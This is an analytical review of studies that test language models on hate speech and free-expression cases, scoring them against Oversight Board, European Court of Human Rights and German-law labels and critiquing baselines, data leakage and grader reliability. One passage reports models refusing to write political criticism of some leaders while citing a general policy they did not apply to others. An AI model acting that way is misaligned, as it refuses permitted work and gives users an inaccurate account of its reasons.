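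A lot has to be cut from the summary of the Swedish case. Its first sentence states that the Board overturned Meta's decisions to remove two posts "which condemned gender-based violence". This reveals both the outcome and the main reason for it, because Meta and the Board disagreed about whether the second post condemned violence or expressed hatred.

Deleting the sentence still leaves a description written by the Board. In the Board's version, the woman in the second video says she is a man-hater but does not hate all men. Meta's *Second Bundled Case About Violence Against Women* (2023) describes her as acknowledging "her generalized hatred of men". Meta's policy prohibits people from admitting to intolerance of a protected group, so a model has strong grounds to remove the video if it reads Meta's description, but less clear grounds if it reads the Board's.

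Suzor and Nelson recognised that the Board's selection of facts can reveal its ruling even after such cuts, so in some cases they used an invented description. For *Violence against women*, they had ChatGPT turn the Board's description of the video into a plausible but fake transcript. The model under test then had to interpret speech, as it would with a real post, instead of relying on someone else's account of it.

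But ChatGPT had only the Board's description to work from. If the Board left out a hostile remark, the transcript would lack it too. ChatGPT may also have added sympathetic or hostile remarks that the woman never made.

### Results on GPT-4 and four later models

A model that matches the Board in 13 of 15 cases could have a true long-run accuracy anywhere from roughly 60 to 98 per cent. A model with a long-run rate of 60 per cent would still get 13 or more right about 3 times in 100, and one with a rate of 98 per cent would get 13 or fewer right about 4 times in 100. By the usual 95 per cent convention, these results are not unlikely enough to rule out either rate.

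Suzor and Nelson later published a table of accuracies for four other models. The table is undated, but it includes Llama 3.1, so it cannot be older than July 2024, when Meta released that model. It covers the Board's decisions and a second set of posts drawn from work by Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes. The second set has ten examples of counterspeech that an automated tool had wrongly flagged and ten of politely worded hatred that the tool had missed, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 0.50 on it.

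| Posts and method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board decisions, single prompt | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Board decisions, eight answers pooled | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Counterspeech and polite hatred, single prompt | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Counterspeech and polite hatred, eight answers pooled | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

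With the single prompt, the model reasoned step by step but saw no worked examples. Suzor and Nelson call the other method a "mix of 8 experts" without explaining it, but it appears to combine eight answers into one. If it works by majority vote, it should help on cases that a model usually gets right and hurt on cases that it usually gets wrong. On the Board's decisions, the method raised the scores of three models and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by ten points. The average score of the four models rose only from 0.78 to 0.80.

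The table is weak evidence about which model is best. Suzor and Nelson do not state how many Board decisions it covers. With 15 cases and one attempt at each, a model could score 0.87 or 0.93 but not 0.88, so they must have used a different number of cases or averaged several attempts. If the number was close to 15, the best and worst single-prompt scores differ by two or three cases, and the gap almost disappears with pooling.

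### What could have raised the score

Suzor and Nelson treated the Board's decisions as correct answers and tried variations of the prompts to find a chain that gave consistently good results on those same decisions. The score of 13 out of 15 therefore partly measures how well they fitted the prompts to the cases. If one wording of a step got the Swedish video wrong and another got it right, they had a reason to keep the second, even if it would do no better on a new post. Putting failed responses into the prompt carries a further risk, because if the model is tested again on the same case, the prompt may already contain the correction. They do not report whether they guarded against this.

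They called the work exploratory and said their method did not suit large-scale testing on held-out data, meaning cases not used to develop the prompts. But they could have run a small test by developing the prompts on rulings from 2021 and 2022 and then scoring them once on rulings from 2023.

Suzor and Nelson report no majority baseline and do not list the fifteen decisions, but the Board's known outcomes limit what the baseline could be. In at least three hate speech cases from the period, the Board ruled that the content should not be on the platform: a post with a slur against Azerbaijanis, a Dutch video of people in blackface, and the Knin cartoon. In at least three others, it ruled that the content should be allowed: a post about Muslims by a user in Myanmar, a video of a protest in Colombia, and two Swedish posts, which it decided together. If all six decisions are among the fifteen,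 always giving the more common answer would have been right in 8 to 12 cases, one to five fewer than GPT-4.

The rate at which the Board overturns Meta does not supply this baseline, since overturning can mean either removal or restoration. The rate matters only if the case description reveals Meta's decision, because a model could then do well simply by contradicting it. Gizmodo's *Facebook’s Supreme Court Receives an Appeal Every 24 Seconds* reports that the Board overturned Meta in 75 per cent of 12 cases in 2022, and the Oversight Board puts the rate at around 90 per cent for 2023. Both figures cover all policies. The 2023 figure is especially high because 29 of the 53 decisions were short rulings on cases in which Meta had already reversed its decision.

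The models may also have seen some of the rulings in training, because the Board published its first hate speech rulings in January 2021 and the four models in the later table came out in 2024. Suzor and Nelson list performance on unseen content among the challenges they still had to examine.

Suzor has been a member of the Oversight Board since 2020 and was a member when it decided all fifteen cases. He knows better than most researchers how the Board reads a post. But anyone who knows a ruling may find it hard to separate fact from interpretation when shortening a summary, or may prefer model explanations that sound like the Board's. Someone who had not read the rulings could have prepared the descriptions and judged the explanations instead.

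Suzor and Nelson use the Board's decisions to calibrate a tool that could apply standards in new contexts. Despite the pilot's title, they do not regard it as a contest, and they write that they are not trying to recreate the Board's deliberation or its role in setting norms. They are also not fully confident that the Board decided every case correctly. Developing prompts on known decisions is reasonable for calibration, since a developer needs some examples to start from. But the tool's value depends on its performance in new contexts, and a score on the calibration cases is little evidence of that.

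### How they judged the reasons

Suzor and Nelson assessed explanations as well as outcomes, but they report no score for the explanations. Their evaluation was mainly qualitative. They asked whether an explanation made the outcome understandable and gave some confidence that valid, verifiable reasons could support it. *Content Moderation by LLM* (2024) argues that, because people may disagree about which decision is correct in hard cases, a decision's legitimacy depends on the quality of its explanation and on a fair procedure in which users can take part. On this view, a language model is more useful for explaining decisions and for sorting hard cases from easy ones than for raising accuracy.

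The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study that Suzor helped to lead, warns that the reasons models give are not a reliable account of their behaviour. The Board asked ten commercial models to write material criticising governments and leaders. Models sometimes refused to criticise the leaders of Saudi Arabia or China, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders. Someone who saw only the refusal would have had no reason to doubt this explanation, but the same model would then write a flyer against Donald Trump or King Charles III.

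The same caution applies to the pilot. If GPT-4 restores the Swedish video and explains that the speaker was condemning violence, its explanation matches the Board's stated reasoning, but that consideration may not have affected its decision. To test whether it did, a researcher would have to change that part of the case, for example by removing the speaker's remarks about violence, and see whether the model's decision changed.

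### Written rules and AI enforcement

The pilot relies on the idea that a model can apply Meta's written policy if someone breaks it into steps. In *Bending the Rules*, Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) argue that models enforce such policies differently from how companies write them. They begin with the distinction in legal theory between rules and standards. A rule settles the result in advance, as a 50 mph speed limit does. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, requires the person applying it to weigh the circumstances.

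Meta's hate speech policy has become more like a set of rules. It grew from about 50 words in 2011 to 1,600 by the end of 2024, with definitions, examples and exceptions, and Meta's January 2025 revision cut it only to about 1,300. A language model that enforces this policy combines a vast number of patterns from its training, which Keydar and colleagues call "rules by the millions". The model seems to apply a standard because its decisions respond to context, but nobody can list the patterns or tell how much each one counted. Developers could train a model to follow the written rules more literally, but it would lose some of the sensitivity to context that makes language models attractive for moderation.

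In one example, Keydar and colleagues gave Google's Gemini a one-sentence definition of hate speech and the claim that nearly every major television channel and advertising medium in the United States is Jewish-owned. Gemini classified the claim as hate speech. It answered "not hate speech" when they attributed the claim to the *New York Times*, and "hate speech" when they attributed it to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Gemini's explanation for the newspaper version was that the statement presents a claim about ownership without expressing hatred. This is also true of the unattributed version, which has the same wording, so the explanation does not account for the different answers.

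Keydar and colleagues conclude that the model responds to context systematically, but three examples are too few to show this. Their prompt also gave Gemini little guidance on how to reach its answer. Suzor and Nelson's chain takes the model through the policy step by step, which makes the answer more likely to follow the written text.

The pilot's score cannot show whether the model applied Meta's policy, because a model with a good general sense of what people consider hateful could match many of the Board's outcomes without using the policy at all. Suzor and Nelson's later work gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. They based their prompt for the counterspeech examples on a definition by the scholar Katharine Gelber, which takes systemic discrimination into account, and then used the same method on the Board's decisions. If they kept Gelber's definition, the four models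 reached accuracies of 0.72 to 0.88 with a definition the Board had not applied. A more direct test would reverse one clause of the policy and check whether the model's answers changed accordingly.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested newer models, including Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6, but does not appear to use Board rulings. The models applied written moderation policies and cited the rules they relied on. Their decisions were highly consistent with one another, but 36.7 per cent of the rules were never cited by either Gemini 3.5 or GPT-5.6. Some of those rules may not have applied to any post in the test, so the figure does not prove that the models ignored them. When the two models disagreed on a decision, they also cited noticeably different rules.

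Meta announced in May 2025 that it was testing language models trained on its Community Standards and was already using them to remove content from review queues. Keydar and colleagues doubt that the Oversight Board can supervise this kind of enforcement, since the Board concentrates on individual decisions and the wording of policies. In one of the Board's earliest cases, Facebook asked it to focus on the outcome of enforcement and not on the method. A test that only compares a model's decisions with the Board's rulings also doesn't examine how the model reached them.

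### Newer models and newer rulings

Nobody appears to have published a full paper on the pilot or a rerun with models from 2025 or 2026. Nelson and Suzor's *GPT4 v the Oversight Board* (2025), a short abstract in the January 2025 conference proceedings, repeats the claim about almost all cases without adding figures. The Board's own 2026 study asked models to write political criticism rather than judge posts. The published accuracies therefore describe models that their developers have since replaced, and current models may do better.

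Researchers could rerun the pilot on newer cases. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists rulings from 2026, including one on five posts that used slurs self-referentially or in a positive context and one on an image of a Jewish man laughing with the devil. Both are summary decisions, which the Board issues when Meta reverses its original decision after the Board selects the case, so they may be easier than the pilot's cases. Researchers would need to give the model the policy that applied to each post, because Meta relaxed its hate speech rules in January 2025 and the correct answer for the same words may have changed.

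## Tests against European Court of Human Rights judgments

In August 2026 Raina and colleagues published a test of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released that March, on recent free-expression judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The model reached the Court's outcome in 17 or 18 of 22 cases, depending on the prompt, while always answering "violation" would have been right in 17. Law students who rated the model's reasons found that it nearly always went through the steps of the Article 10 test but was weakest on necessity, the step that decides most cases.

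Raina and colleagues' results are evidence about how a model applies the Article 10 test in general, but they do not show how well it handles hate speech. The researchers chose 30 cases because the cases concerned Article 10, which also protects journalists' sources, criticism of officials and prisoners' access to reading matter. They do not list the cases in the paper or state how many involve hate speech or incitement, and the case they discuss in most detail involves neither.

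### Three ways of asking

For each case, the model received the facts and the relevant national law (about 5,000 words on average) and the application numbers of the precedents that the Court had cited. It had to predict whether the state had violated Article 10 and give its reasons in up to 1,000 words, citing precedents from the list and paragraphs of the facts.

Raina and colleagues compared three prompts. The brief prompt told the model to apply the Court's standards but did not describe them. The expert prompt, which a legal specialist prepared, set out the four Article 10 questions in order, with instructions on when an answer settles the case. For the guide prompt, the model read the Court's guide to Article 10, wrote a step-by-step method based on it, and applied that method to the case.

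The expert prompt contains a serious error, at least as printed in the appendix. Its last step is to predict a violation if the restriction can be defended as necessary, and no violation if it cannot. This reverses the law, and a model that followed it would have got many cases wrong. GPT-5.4 did as well with this prompt as with the guide prompt, so either the error is only in the printed version or the model did not follow that step. If it did not follow the step, it relied on prior knowledge of Article 10 as well as the expert's instructions.

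### Outcomes no better than a constant answer

On the 22 cases that the students rated, GPT-5.4 had an accuracy of 0.82 with the brief prompt and 0.77 with the expert and guide prompts, against a majority baseline of 0.77. Raina and colleagues report that any two prompts differed in at most one case, so the expert and guide prompts went wrong in the same five cases, and the brief prompt in four of those five.

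The model gave 17 correct answers out of 22, so its kappa could be anywhere from 0 to 0.52. It would be 0 if the model always answered "violation", and 0.52 if it recognised all five non-violations but misjudged five of the violations. Raina and colleagues do not publish the breakdown needed to calculate it, but they list a bias towards predicting violations among the model's recurring errors, so the true figure is probably near the lower end.

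This bias would matter a great deal in hate speech cases, because a model that always predicts that the state will lose will be wrong when the Court upholds a restriction, as it did with the conviction of the cartoonist in *Leroy v France*. Raina and colleagues warn that a model with this bias could systematically misjudge the minority of cases in which a restriction is justified. Their sample has only five cases without a violation, too few to measure how often this error occurs.

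### *Tergek v Türkiye*

GPT-5.4 got *Tergek v Türkiye* (April 2025) wrong with all three prompts. The applicant was serving a prison sentence for belonging to an organisation that Turkey regards as terrorist. In October 2018 his sister sent him 31 pages printed from the internet, and in December his wife sent another 61. He said the pages contained exercises for an injured ankle and material for a distance-learning course in real-estate management.

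The prison withheld both sets. A judge overturned the first decision because nobody had assessed what the documents contained, and the applicant received his sister's pages about a year late. He never received his wife's pages. The prison board had relied on the general risks of internet printouts without discussing what those pages contained, and the courts upheld its decision. Turkey's Constitutional Court dismissed his complaint, citing its earlier ruling in *Diyadin Akdemir* (2018).

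The European Court of Human Rights found that the refusal to deliver the wife's printouts was not a violation. The appendix to the study by Raina and colleagues shows the Court's assessment beside the model's answers. The table below compares that assessment with the model's answer to the expert prompt.

| Question | The Court | GPT-5.4 with the expert prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Was there an interference? | Yes | Yes, with both sets of documents |
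| Was it lawful? | Yes, and the parties did not dispute it | Probably not, because the reasons were generic and inconsistent |
| Did it have a legitimate aim? | Yes: national security and preventing disorder and crime | Plausibly, but the authorities had not shown that these documents posed a risk |
| Was it necessary? | Yes, because checking every printout would overburden staff, printouts go through no checks before publication, and prisoners can get books in other ways | No, because nobody had examined the content or considered removing only the problematic pages |
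| Outcome | No violation | Violation |

GPT-5.4's answer differed from the Court's judgment on whether a prison may refuse a whole category of documents. The answer was based on the assumption that the authorities had to assess these particular pages. The Court accepted a general rule, partly because the Constitutional Court had weighed prisoners' access to information against the workload of prisons and the risk of hidden messages. The European Court saw no reason to substitute its own view.

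Raina and colleagues suggest that the model lacked the tacit knowledge that a prison needs a workable system, but one of the main reasons was stated in its input. Paragraph 23 of the facts summarised *Diyadin Akdemir*, including its finding that inspecting photocopies individually would place an unreasonable burden on prisons and courts. None of the three answers cites that paragraph, though all of them cite paragraph 16, where the Constitutional Court refers to the earlier ruling, and criticise the reference as a mere formula.

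The model also misused a precedent. In *Animal Defenders International v the United Kingdom* (2013), the Court had held that a general measure can be more practical than examining each case, which may lead to uncertainty, cost, delay and arbitrary decisions. The Court relied on this point in *Tergek*, but all three answers cite *Animal Defenders* as authority for requiring an individual assessment. The model had only the application number, so it had to recall what the judgment decided or guess.

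On lawfulness, the answer to the expert prompt states that the facts strongly support a finding that the interference was unlawful, then moves to the next question. Raina and colleagues criticise this as vague, since the Court always reaches a firm conclusion and a finding of unlawfulness would have ended the analysis. They also object that the model gave weight to the lower court's view that the withholding was unlawful, although the Constitutional Court had ruled the opposite.

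The model had less information than the Court. The Court's assessment refers to ten numbered paragraphs from earlier in the judgment, and six of them contain the government's submissions, which were not in the model's input. The government argued, among other things, that prisoners convicted of terrorism receive so many documents that messages between members of an organisation could pass unnoticed. The input also gave no indication that the parties agreed on lawfulness. The model's answer is a reasonable argument for the applicant, but a poor prediction of what the Court would do.

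Mistral Medium 3.5, a model from the French company Mistral, made the same error as GPT-5.4. Raina and colleagues gave it the case with the brief and expert prompts. It found the interference lawful, as the Court did, but predicted a violation because nobody had assessed the content.

### How law students rated the reasons

Raina and colleagues recruited three senior law students with extensive training in Strasbourg case law and had an expert supervise them. Each student read the facts, the Court's assessment and two of the model's three answers side by side. They marked whether each of the four steps was present and rated how comprehensive it was compared with the Court's version, from 1 to 5, or 0 if the step was missing. They also rated how concise the whole answer was. The table shows their average ratings and the accuracy for each prompt.

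| Prompt | Accuracy | Steps present | Comprehensiveness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0.82 | 96% | 3.95 | 3.87 |
| Expert | 0.77 | 100% | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Guide | 0.77 | 99% | 4.22 | 4.10 |

The model covered nearly every step of the test even with the brief prompt. It most often left out lawfulness, which the students found missing from about one in ten answers to that prompt. The expert prompt removed almost all such gaps and produced the most comprehensive answers, and all three students ranked the prompts in the same order. Part of the expert prompt's advantage may come from layout. It required four titled paragraphs, one for each step on the students' rating sheet, so the students could easily find what they had to rate.

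The students rated necessity as the weakest step of the model's analysis with every prompt. In *Tergek*, the answers to the brief and expert prompts both received 2 out of 5 for it. Raina and colleagues describe the model's analysis in general as complete in structure but shallow in substance. That description fits *Tergek* better than it fits the averages, which are close to or above 4. Students who expect the steps of a legal test may rate an answer highly if it covers each one fluently, even if it misses the consideration that decided the case.

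Counting references has a similar weakness. GPT-5.4 cited about 21 paragraphs of the facts per case, compared with the Court's 13, and never invented a paragraph number. It cited 81 to 86 per cent of the paragraphs in its input that the Court had relied on. In *Tergek* it cited three of the four such paragraphs, a respectable 75 per cent, but missed paragraph 23.

The students could rate only the reasons the model gave in its answer. Before answering, GPT-5.4 produced an average of between 1,700 and 3,500 tokens (words or parts of words) of internal reasoning, often more than the answer contained. OpenAI charges for this reasoning but does not show it. Raina and colleagues compare it to a student's rough notes or the judges' private deliberations.

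### Whether better reasons go with correct outcomes

The expert prompt improved the ratings but not the accuracy. The students rated 60 answers, 20 for each prompt. Across these answers, the correlation between comprehensiveness and a correct outcome was 0.08, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Comprehensiveness averaged 4.27 for answers with the correct outcome and 4.20 for those with the wrong one. Raina and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reasoning carries essentially no information about whether the outcome matches the Court's.

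The data are too limited for such a firm conclusion. Even with 60 independent answers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.08 would run from about −0.18 to 0.33, and these answers are not independent. Since all the wrong outcomes came from the same five cases, the calculation mostly compares the model's reasoning in those cases with its reasoning in the other seventeen.

The model's bias towards violations could also produce a correlation near zero. If a model answers "violation" almost regardless of the facts, it will be right whenever the Court found one, whatever the quality of its reasoning. The result would then be weak evidence about a model that distinguishes violations from non-violations, for which better reasoning might well lead to more correct outcomes.

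The students' ratings are also a problem. Their chance-corrected agreement on whether a step was present was low (0.14), largely because the steps were nearly always there. But agreement was also close to zero for comprehensiveness (0.09) and conciseness (0.11), even though their ratings were within one point of each other 87 and 91 per cent of the time, respectively.

Raina and colleagues again attribute these low figures to ratings bunching at 4 and 5, which means the students would often agree by chance. This explanation is less reassuring for comprehensiveness, because two students who choose between 4 and 5 at random will always be within one point. The students agreed that the answers were generally good, but there is little evidence in the figures that they agreed on which answers were better, and a correlation with outcomes depends on differences between answers.

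If 0.09 is the reliability of one student's rating, the average of three students' ratings has a reliability of roughly 0.23. The measured correlation would then be only about 0.48, the square root of 0.23, even if true quality and correct outcomes were perfectly related. Averaging the ratings for the four steps probably makes them somewhat more reliable, but the bunching would still hide a moderate relationship. It is safer to conclude only that a high rating for comprehensiveness did not help to identify the correct answers in this sample.

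### Adding case law: thirteen assembly cases

Supplying more of the Court's case law may help a model that knows the steps but applies them badly. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) tested this in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* on 13 judgments about freedom of assembly. Article 11 of the Convention protects that freedom, and the Court reviews restrictions on it much as it reviews restrictions on expression under Article 10. The cases concern demonstrations and the authorities' responses to them, so they offer evidence about hate speech only by analogy.

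Engel and colleagues used the registry's summaries from before each ruling, not the facts in the final judgments. They tested seven models. Two, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, have training cut-offs in 2023, before the Court decided any of the 13 cases. The other five may have been trained on some of the rulings. They are GPT-5 at low and at high reasoning effort (counted as two models), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro.

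Each model answered under six conditions. In the first, it received only the case summary, and in the second, it also received an outline of the Article 11 test with 16 questions to consider. The other four used retrieval, in which a program searches a body of material for text that seems relevant to the case and adds it to the prompt.

The retrieved material came from the Court's guide to Article 11. One retrieval method searched the guide for passages that resembled the case summary. Another used a map of legal concepts. Engel and colleagues built this map from the guide by linking each step of the test to its questions, precedents and examples. A fifth condition supplied both kinds of material side by side. In the last condition, GPT-5 merged them into an outline that identified the decisive questions and relevant precedents but did not answer the questions.

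| Material added to the case summary | Accuracy, all seven models | Accuracy, GPT-4o | Accuracy, DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning score, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Outline of the legal test | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Passages from the guide | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Map of legal concepts | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Passages and map, side by side | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
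| Passages and map, merged by GPT-5 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The outline of the test made no significant difference to accuracy. Similarly, Raina and colleagues found that explaining the four steps did not improve GPT-5.4's predictions. Retrieved case law improved accuracy on average, although the Court's guide had not helped GPT-5.4. The way the models received the guide may explain the difference. GPT-5.4 condensed the whole guide into a general method before it saw a case, while the retrieval systems selected material for the case at hand. In *Tergek*, for example, a passage about when the Court accepts general measures might have been more useful than another instruction to assess proportionality.

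The models' results differed widely, which the averages do not show. GPT-5 at high effort fell from 11 correct cases out of 13 to 7 when given passages from the guide. Gemini 3 Pro got only 5 right without added material and 11 with the merged outline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got all 13 right from the summaries alone, perhaps because it remembered some of the rulings. A later knowledge cut-off does not guarantee such a result, however, since Gemini 3 Pro has the same listed cut-off of January 2025 and got only 5 right.

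Engel and colleagues conclude that doctrine strongly guides the models. Their results for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are the best evidence for this, because neither model could have learned the outcomes in training. But GPT-4o's improvement from 0.77 to 1.00 amounts to three cases. The 4,914 observations in the statistical analysis come from repeated runs and repeated grading of the same 13 cases, so the estimates that account for this repetition are less certain.

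Engel and colleagues give no majority baseline and do not report in how many of the 13 cases the court found a violation. If it was ten, always answering "violation" would match the score GPT-4o got without added material. If it was all 13, the same strategy would get a perfect score, and retrieval might have helped only by pushing the models towards that answer.

The added material may also have revealed some outcomes. The Court's guide dates from 2025, after at least some of the rulings, and Engel and colleagues do not report removing the test cases from it. In the merged condition, GPT-5 prepared the outline, and its training data run to September 2024. The outline could therefore have given GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 hints about some rulings in GPT-5's training data, even though GPT-5 was instructed not to make predictions. Engel and colleagues also added the merged condition after registering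 their study plans, so its high score needs confirmation on new cases.

When a model's predicted outcome differed from the Court's, the plan was for another model to judge whether the answer was still defensible given the limited facts. This would separate answers a competent lawyer might have argued, such as GPT-5.4's in *Tergek*, from plain legal errors. The published results give no figures for these judgments, so they do not show how many of the wrong predictions were defensible.

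Model graders rated each answer on eight criteria, and their ratings make up 85% of the reasoning scores in the table. Automatic text comparisons make up the other 15%. The largest improvements were in the use of precedents and the citation of sources, which together account for 25 of the graders' 85 percentage points. Some improvement on these two criteria was almost guaranteed, because the retrieval systems gave the models precedents and paragraph numbers to cite, and the criteria rewarded specific citations.

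Engel and colleagues found a weak link between the quality of a model's reasoning and whether it predicted the outcome correctly. If one picks a correct and an incorrect prediction at random, the correct one has the higher score about 60 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no link. The score combines the quality of the reasoning with that of the retrieved material. For the two conditions without retrieval, the published combined scores are only three quarters of the reasoning scores, although the two should be equal under the stated formula. Those conditions also had the lowest accuracy, so the lower scores probably make the link look stronger than it is.

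Among answers produced without added material, those with better reasoning scores were more often correct, but among answers produced with passages from the guide, they were slightly less often correct. Engel and colleagues suggest that the retrieved passages made up for weak reasoning, so that even poorly argued answers reached the right outcome. If so, the mismatch between reasoning quality and accuracy would be due to the help the model received, not to legal reasoning being irrelevant to the outcome.

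### Looking for the passages behind a prediction

A model's written reasons may not be what produced its answer, so some researchers look for the parts of the input that affected the prediction. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) did this with LEGAL-BERT, a small language model for legal text, which was trained for the study to classify Strasbourg cases as violations or non-violations. It reached an F1 score of 0.77 on data with equal numbers of each. Unlike GPT-5.4, it gives only a classification, without reasons.

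Namazov and colleagues compared two ways of extracting passages. MaRC hides parts of the text to find short passages that are enough to preserve the classifier's prediction. ISR tries several methods of ranking words and picks the passages whose removal changes the prediction most. They applied both to ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five about the right to a fair trial (Article 6) and five about private and family life (Article 8).

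A legal expert selected passages from the same ten cases by hand. A second expert then read each set of passages without the rest of the case and judged whether it supported a finding of violation and whether it was sufficient for one. The passages from ISR met neither criterion in nine of the ten cases, and those from MaRC met neither in seven.

Many of the passages MaRC extracted were unintelligible, such as stray dates, lists of numbers and fragments like "stated that, based". The expert who worked by hand chose whole paragraphs or long continuous parts of them, which kept the order of events clear. These selections were shorter in total than MaRC's and far more useful to the second expert.

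ISR's failure reveals little about how the classifier works, because ISR hardly identified the text the classifier relied on. On a scale where 1 means that the passages fully preserve the classifier's confidence in its prediction, ISR's passages scored 0.28 and randomly chosen ones scored 0.25. MaRC's result is more informative, because its passages scored 0.61 and the expert still rejected most of them. This suggests that the classifier can reach a correct outcome from patterns in the text that a lawyer would not recognise as reasons. The result does not prove this, because the extraction method may have cut meaningful passages into pieces.

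Namazov and colleagues also found many wrong labels in earlier datasets. Ilias Chalkidis and colleagues labelled 5,263 cases as non-violations in a 2019 dataset, but only 1,143 were. Most of the others were inadmissible. The labels also missed violations that the judgment expressed in unexpected wording. A 2021 dataset had far fewer errors, with 1,005 of 1,045 non-violation labels correct. For hate speech, labelling inadmissible cases as non-violations would merge complaints that the Court rejected under Article 17, as in *Belkacem v Belgium*, with restrictions that it examined and found justified.

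### Whether models can grade legal reasoning

Expert ratings are expensive. Namazov and colleagues spent thousands of euros evaluating ten cases. Raina and colleagues tested whether models could replace expert graders. They gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro the students' task and the Court's assessment, and told the models that law students had written the answers.

The graders agreed with the students about which steps were present 96 to 98 per cent of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when the steps are nearly always present. They also ranked the three prompts in the same order as the students. However, their comprehensiveness scores for individual answers correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Agreement was much higher among the three graders than among the students, with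 chance-corrected coefficients of 0.41 and 0.09 respectively.

Raina and colleagues conclude that the graders are reliable but not valid: their scores are consistent but do not measure what human raters see. The low agreement among the students makes this hard to establish. By the rough calculation above, even a grader that measured quality perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with the students' average. The graders may share a bias, or they may agree on real differences that the students' ratings were too noisy to show. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need answers that vary more in quality and experts who agree on how to rank them.

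The graders and the students differed on where the model's reasoning was weakest, which matters for Article 10. The students found the most serious weaknesses in the necessity step, while the graders gave their lowest scores to legitimate aims for the brief and expert prompts. Few cases are decided on legitimate aims, so a researcher who relied on the graders might try to improve the wrong part of the reasoning.

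Absolute scores are also unstable. In an earlier abstract of the study, Raina and colleagues reported that human evaluation was stricter than the graders, but in the full paper the students were slightly more generous on comprehensiveness. On conciseness, the graders hardly agreed with one another, with a coefficient of 0.08. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored the answers nearly half a point higher than the students did on average, and Claude Opus 4.7 about half a point lower.

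Namazov and colleagues compared three older open-weight models, Llama 3.1 (70B), Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 2 (27B), with their second expert. The models judged the same 30 sets of passages, ten from each extraction method and ten from the first expert. Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.23 to 0.40, depending on the model, the question and whether the prompt included examples of the expert's judgments. The best result, for Llama, had a 95 per cent interval from 0.05 to 0.71, so its true agreement with the expert could be anywhere from almost nil to fairly good. Examples improved some results and worsened others.

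These findings limit what the reasoning scores from Engel and colleagues can show. Engel and colleagues used no human raters, and their graders included versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini that were also being tested. The graders used by Raina and colleagues ranked the prompts as the students did, which gives some support to comparisons between conditions, such as the higher scores with retrieval. It gives much less support to the score of any single answer, or to the claim that an answer scoring 0.78 is well reasoned by the standards of a Strasbourg lawyer.

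## Supplying the law: tests under national incitement statutes

The text of a criminal offence is usually only a paragraph or two, so the whole provision fits in a prompt. Most of these tests use section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, which punishes incitement to hatred. Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall (2025), in *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?*, tried ten kinds of prompt on four open-weight models (which anyone can download and run). None of the models came close to the level of agreement among prosecutors. Von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, got much better results from some models by asking about each element of the offence separately and combining the answers with fixed rules. Both studies use labels that prosecutors or trained annotators gave to posts as the reference answers, not court rulings.

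### The elements of section 130(1)

A person commits this offence either by inciting hatred against a protected group or calling for violent or arbitrary measures against it, or by violating human dignity through insulting, maliciously maligning or defaming such a group. The target can be a national, racial or religious group, a group defined by ethnic origin, a section of the population, or an individual whom the speaker attacks for belonging to one of these. The speaker must also act in a manner suited to disturbing the public peace, though no disturbance has to follow. The penalty is three months to five years in prison.

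The German courts have defined several of these terms more narrowly than an ordinary reader might. To incite hatred, the words must be capable of creating or intensifying an emotionally heightened, hostile attitude towards the group, and the speaker must intend this. Expressing rejection or contempt is not enough. A call for violence must be aimed at making others decide to commit it, and violence includes forcible expulsion. A model given only the text of the statute can apply these definitions only if it learned them in training.

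### How the posts got their labels

Both studies use a dataset of 1,000 German posts from *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues, 2022). That paper bases its labels on a 2008 European Union decision that requires every member state to punish incitement to hatred or violence. Section 130 puts the decision into effect in Germany. The paper reduces the offence to two main questions: whether the post addresses a protected group or one of its members, and whether it incites hatred or violence against them. If both answers are yes, the post counts as punishable.

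For example, a post complaining that too few synagogues were on fire counts as punishable because it incites violence against Jews. A post calling for left-wingers to be shot also incites violence but does not count as punishable, because the EU decision does not protect political groups.

The labels do not match section 130(1) exactly.

| Element | Section 130(1) | Labels in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
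| Protected groups | National, racial, religious and ethnic groups, and sections of the population, such as refugees | Groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin |
| Conduct | Inciting hatred, calling for violent or arbitrary measures, or violating human dignity | Inciting hatred or inciting violence |
| Public peace | The manner must be suited to disturbing it | Not labelled |

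A post calling for violence against refugees can therefore break German law and still be labelled "not punishable". This is not rare, since foreigners and migrants are the group the posts mention most often. A post can also be labelled punishable without breaking the law, because the annotators did not consider whether posts could disturb the public peace.

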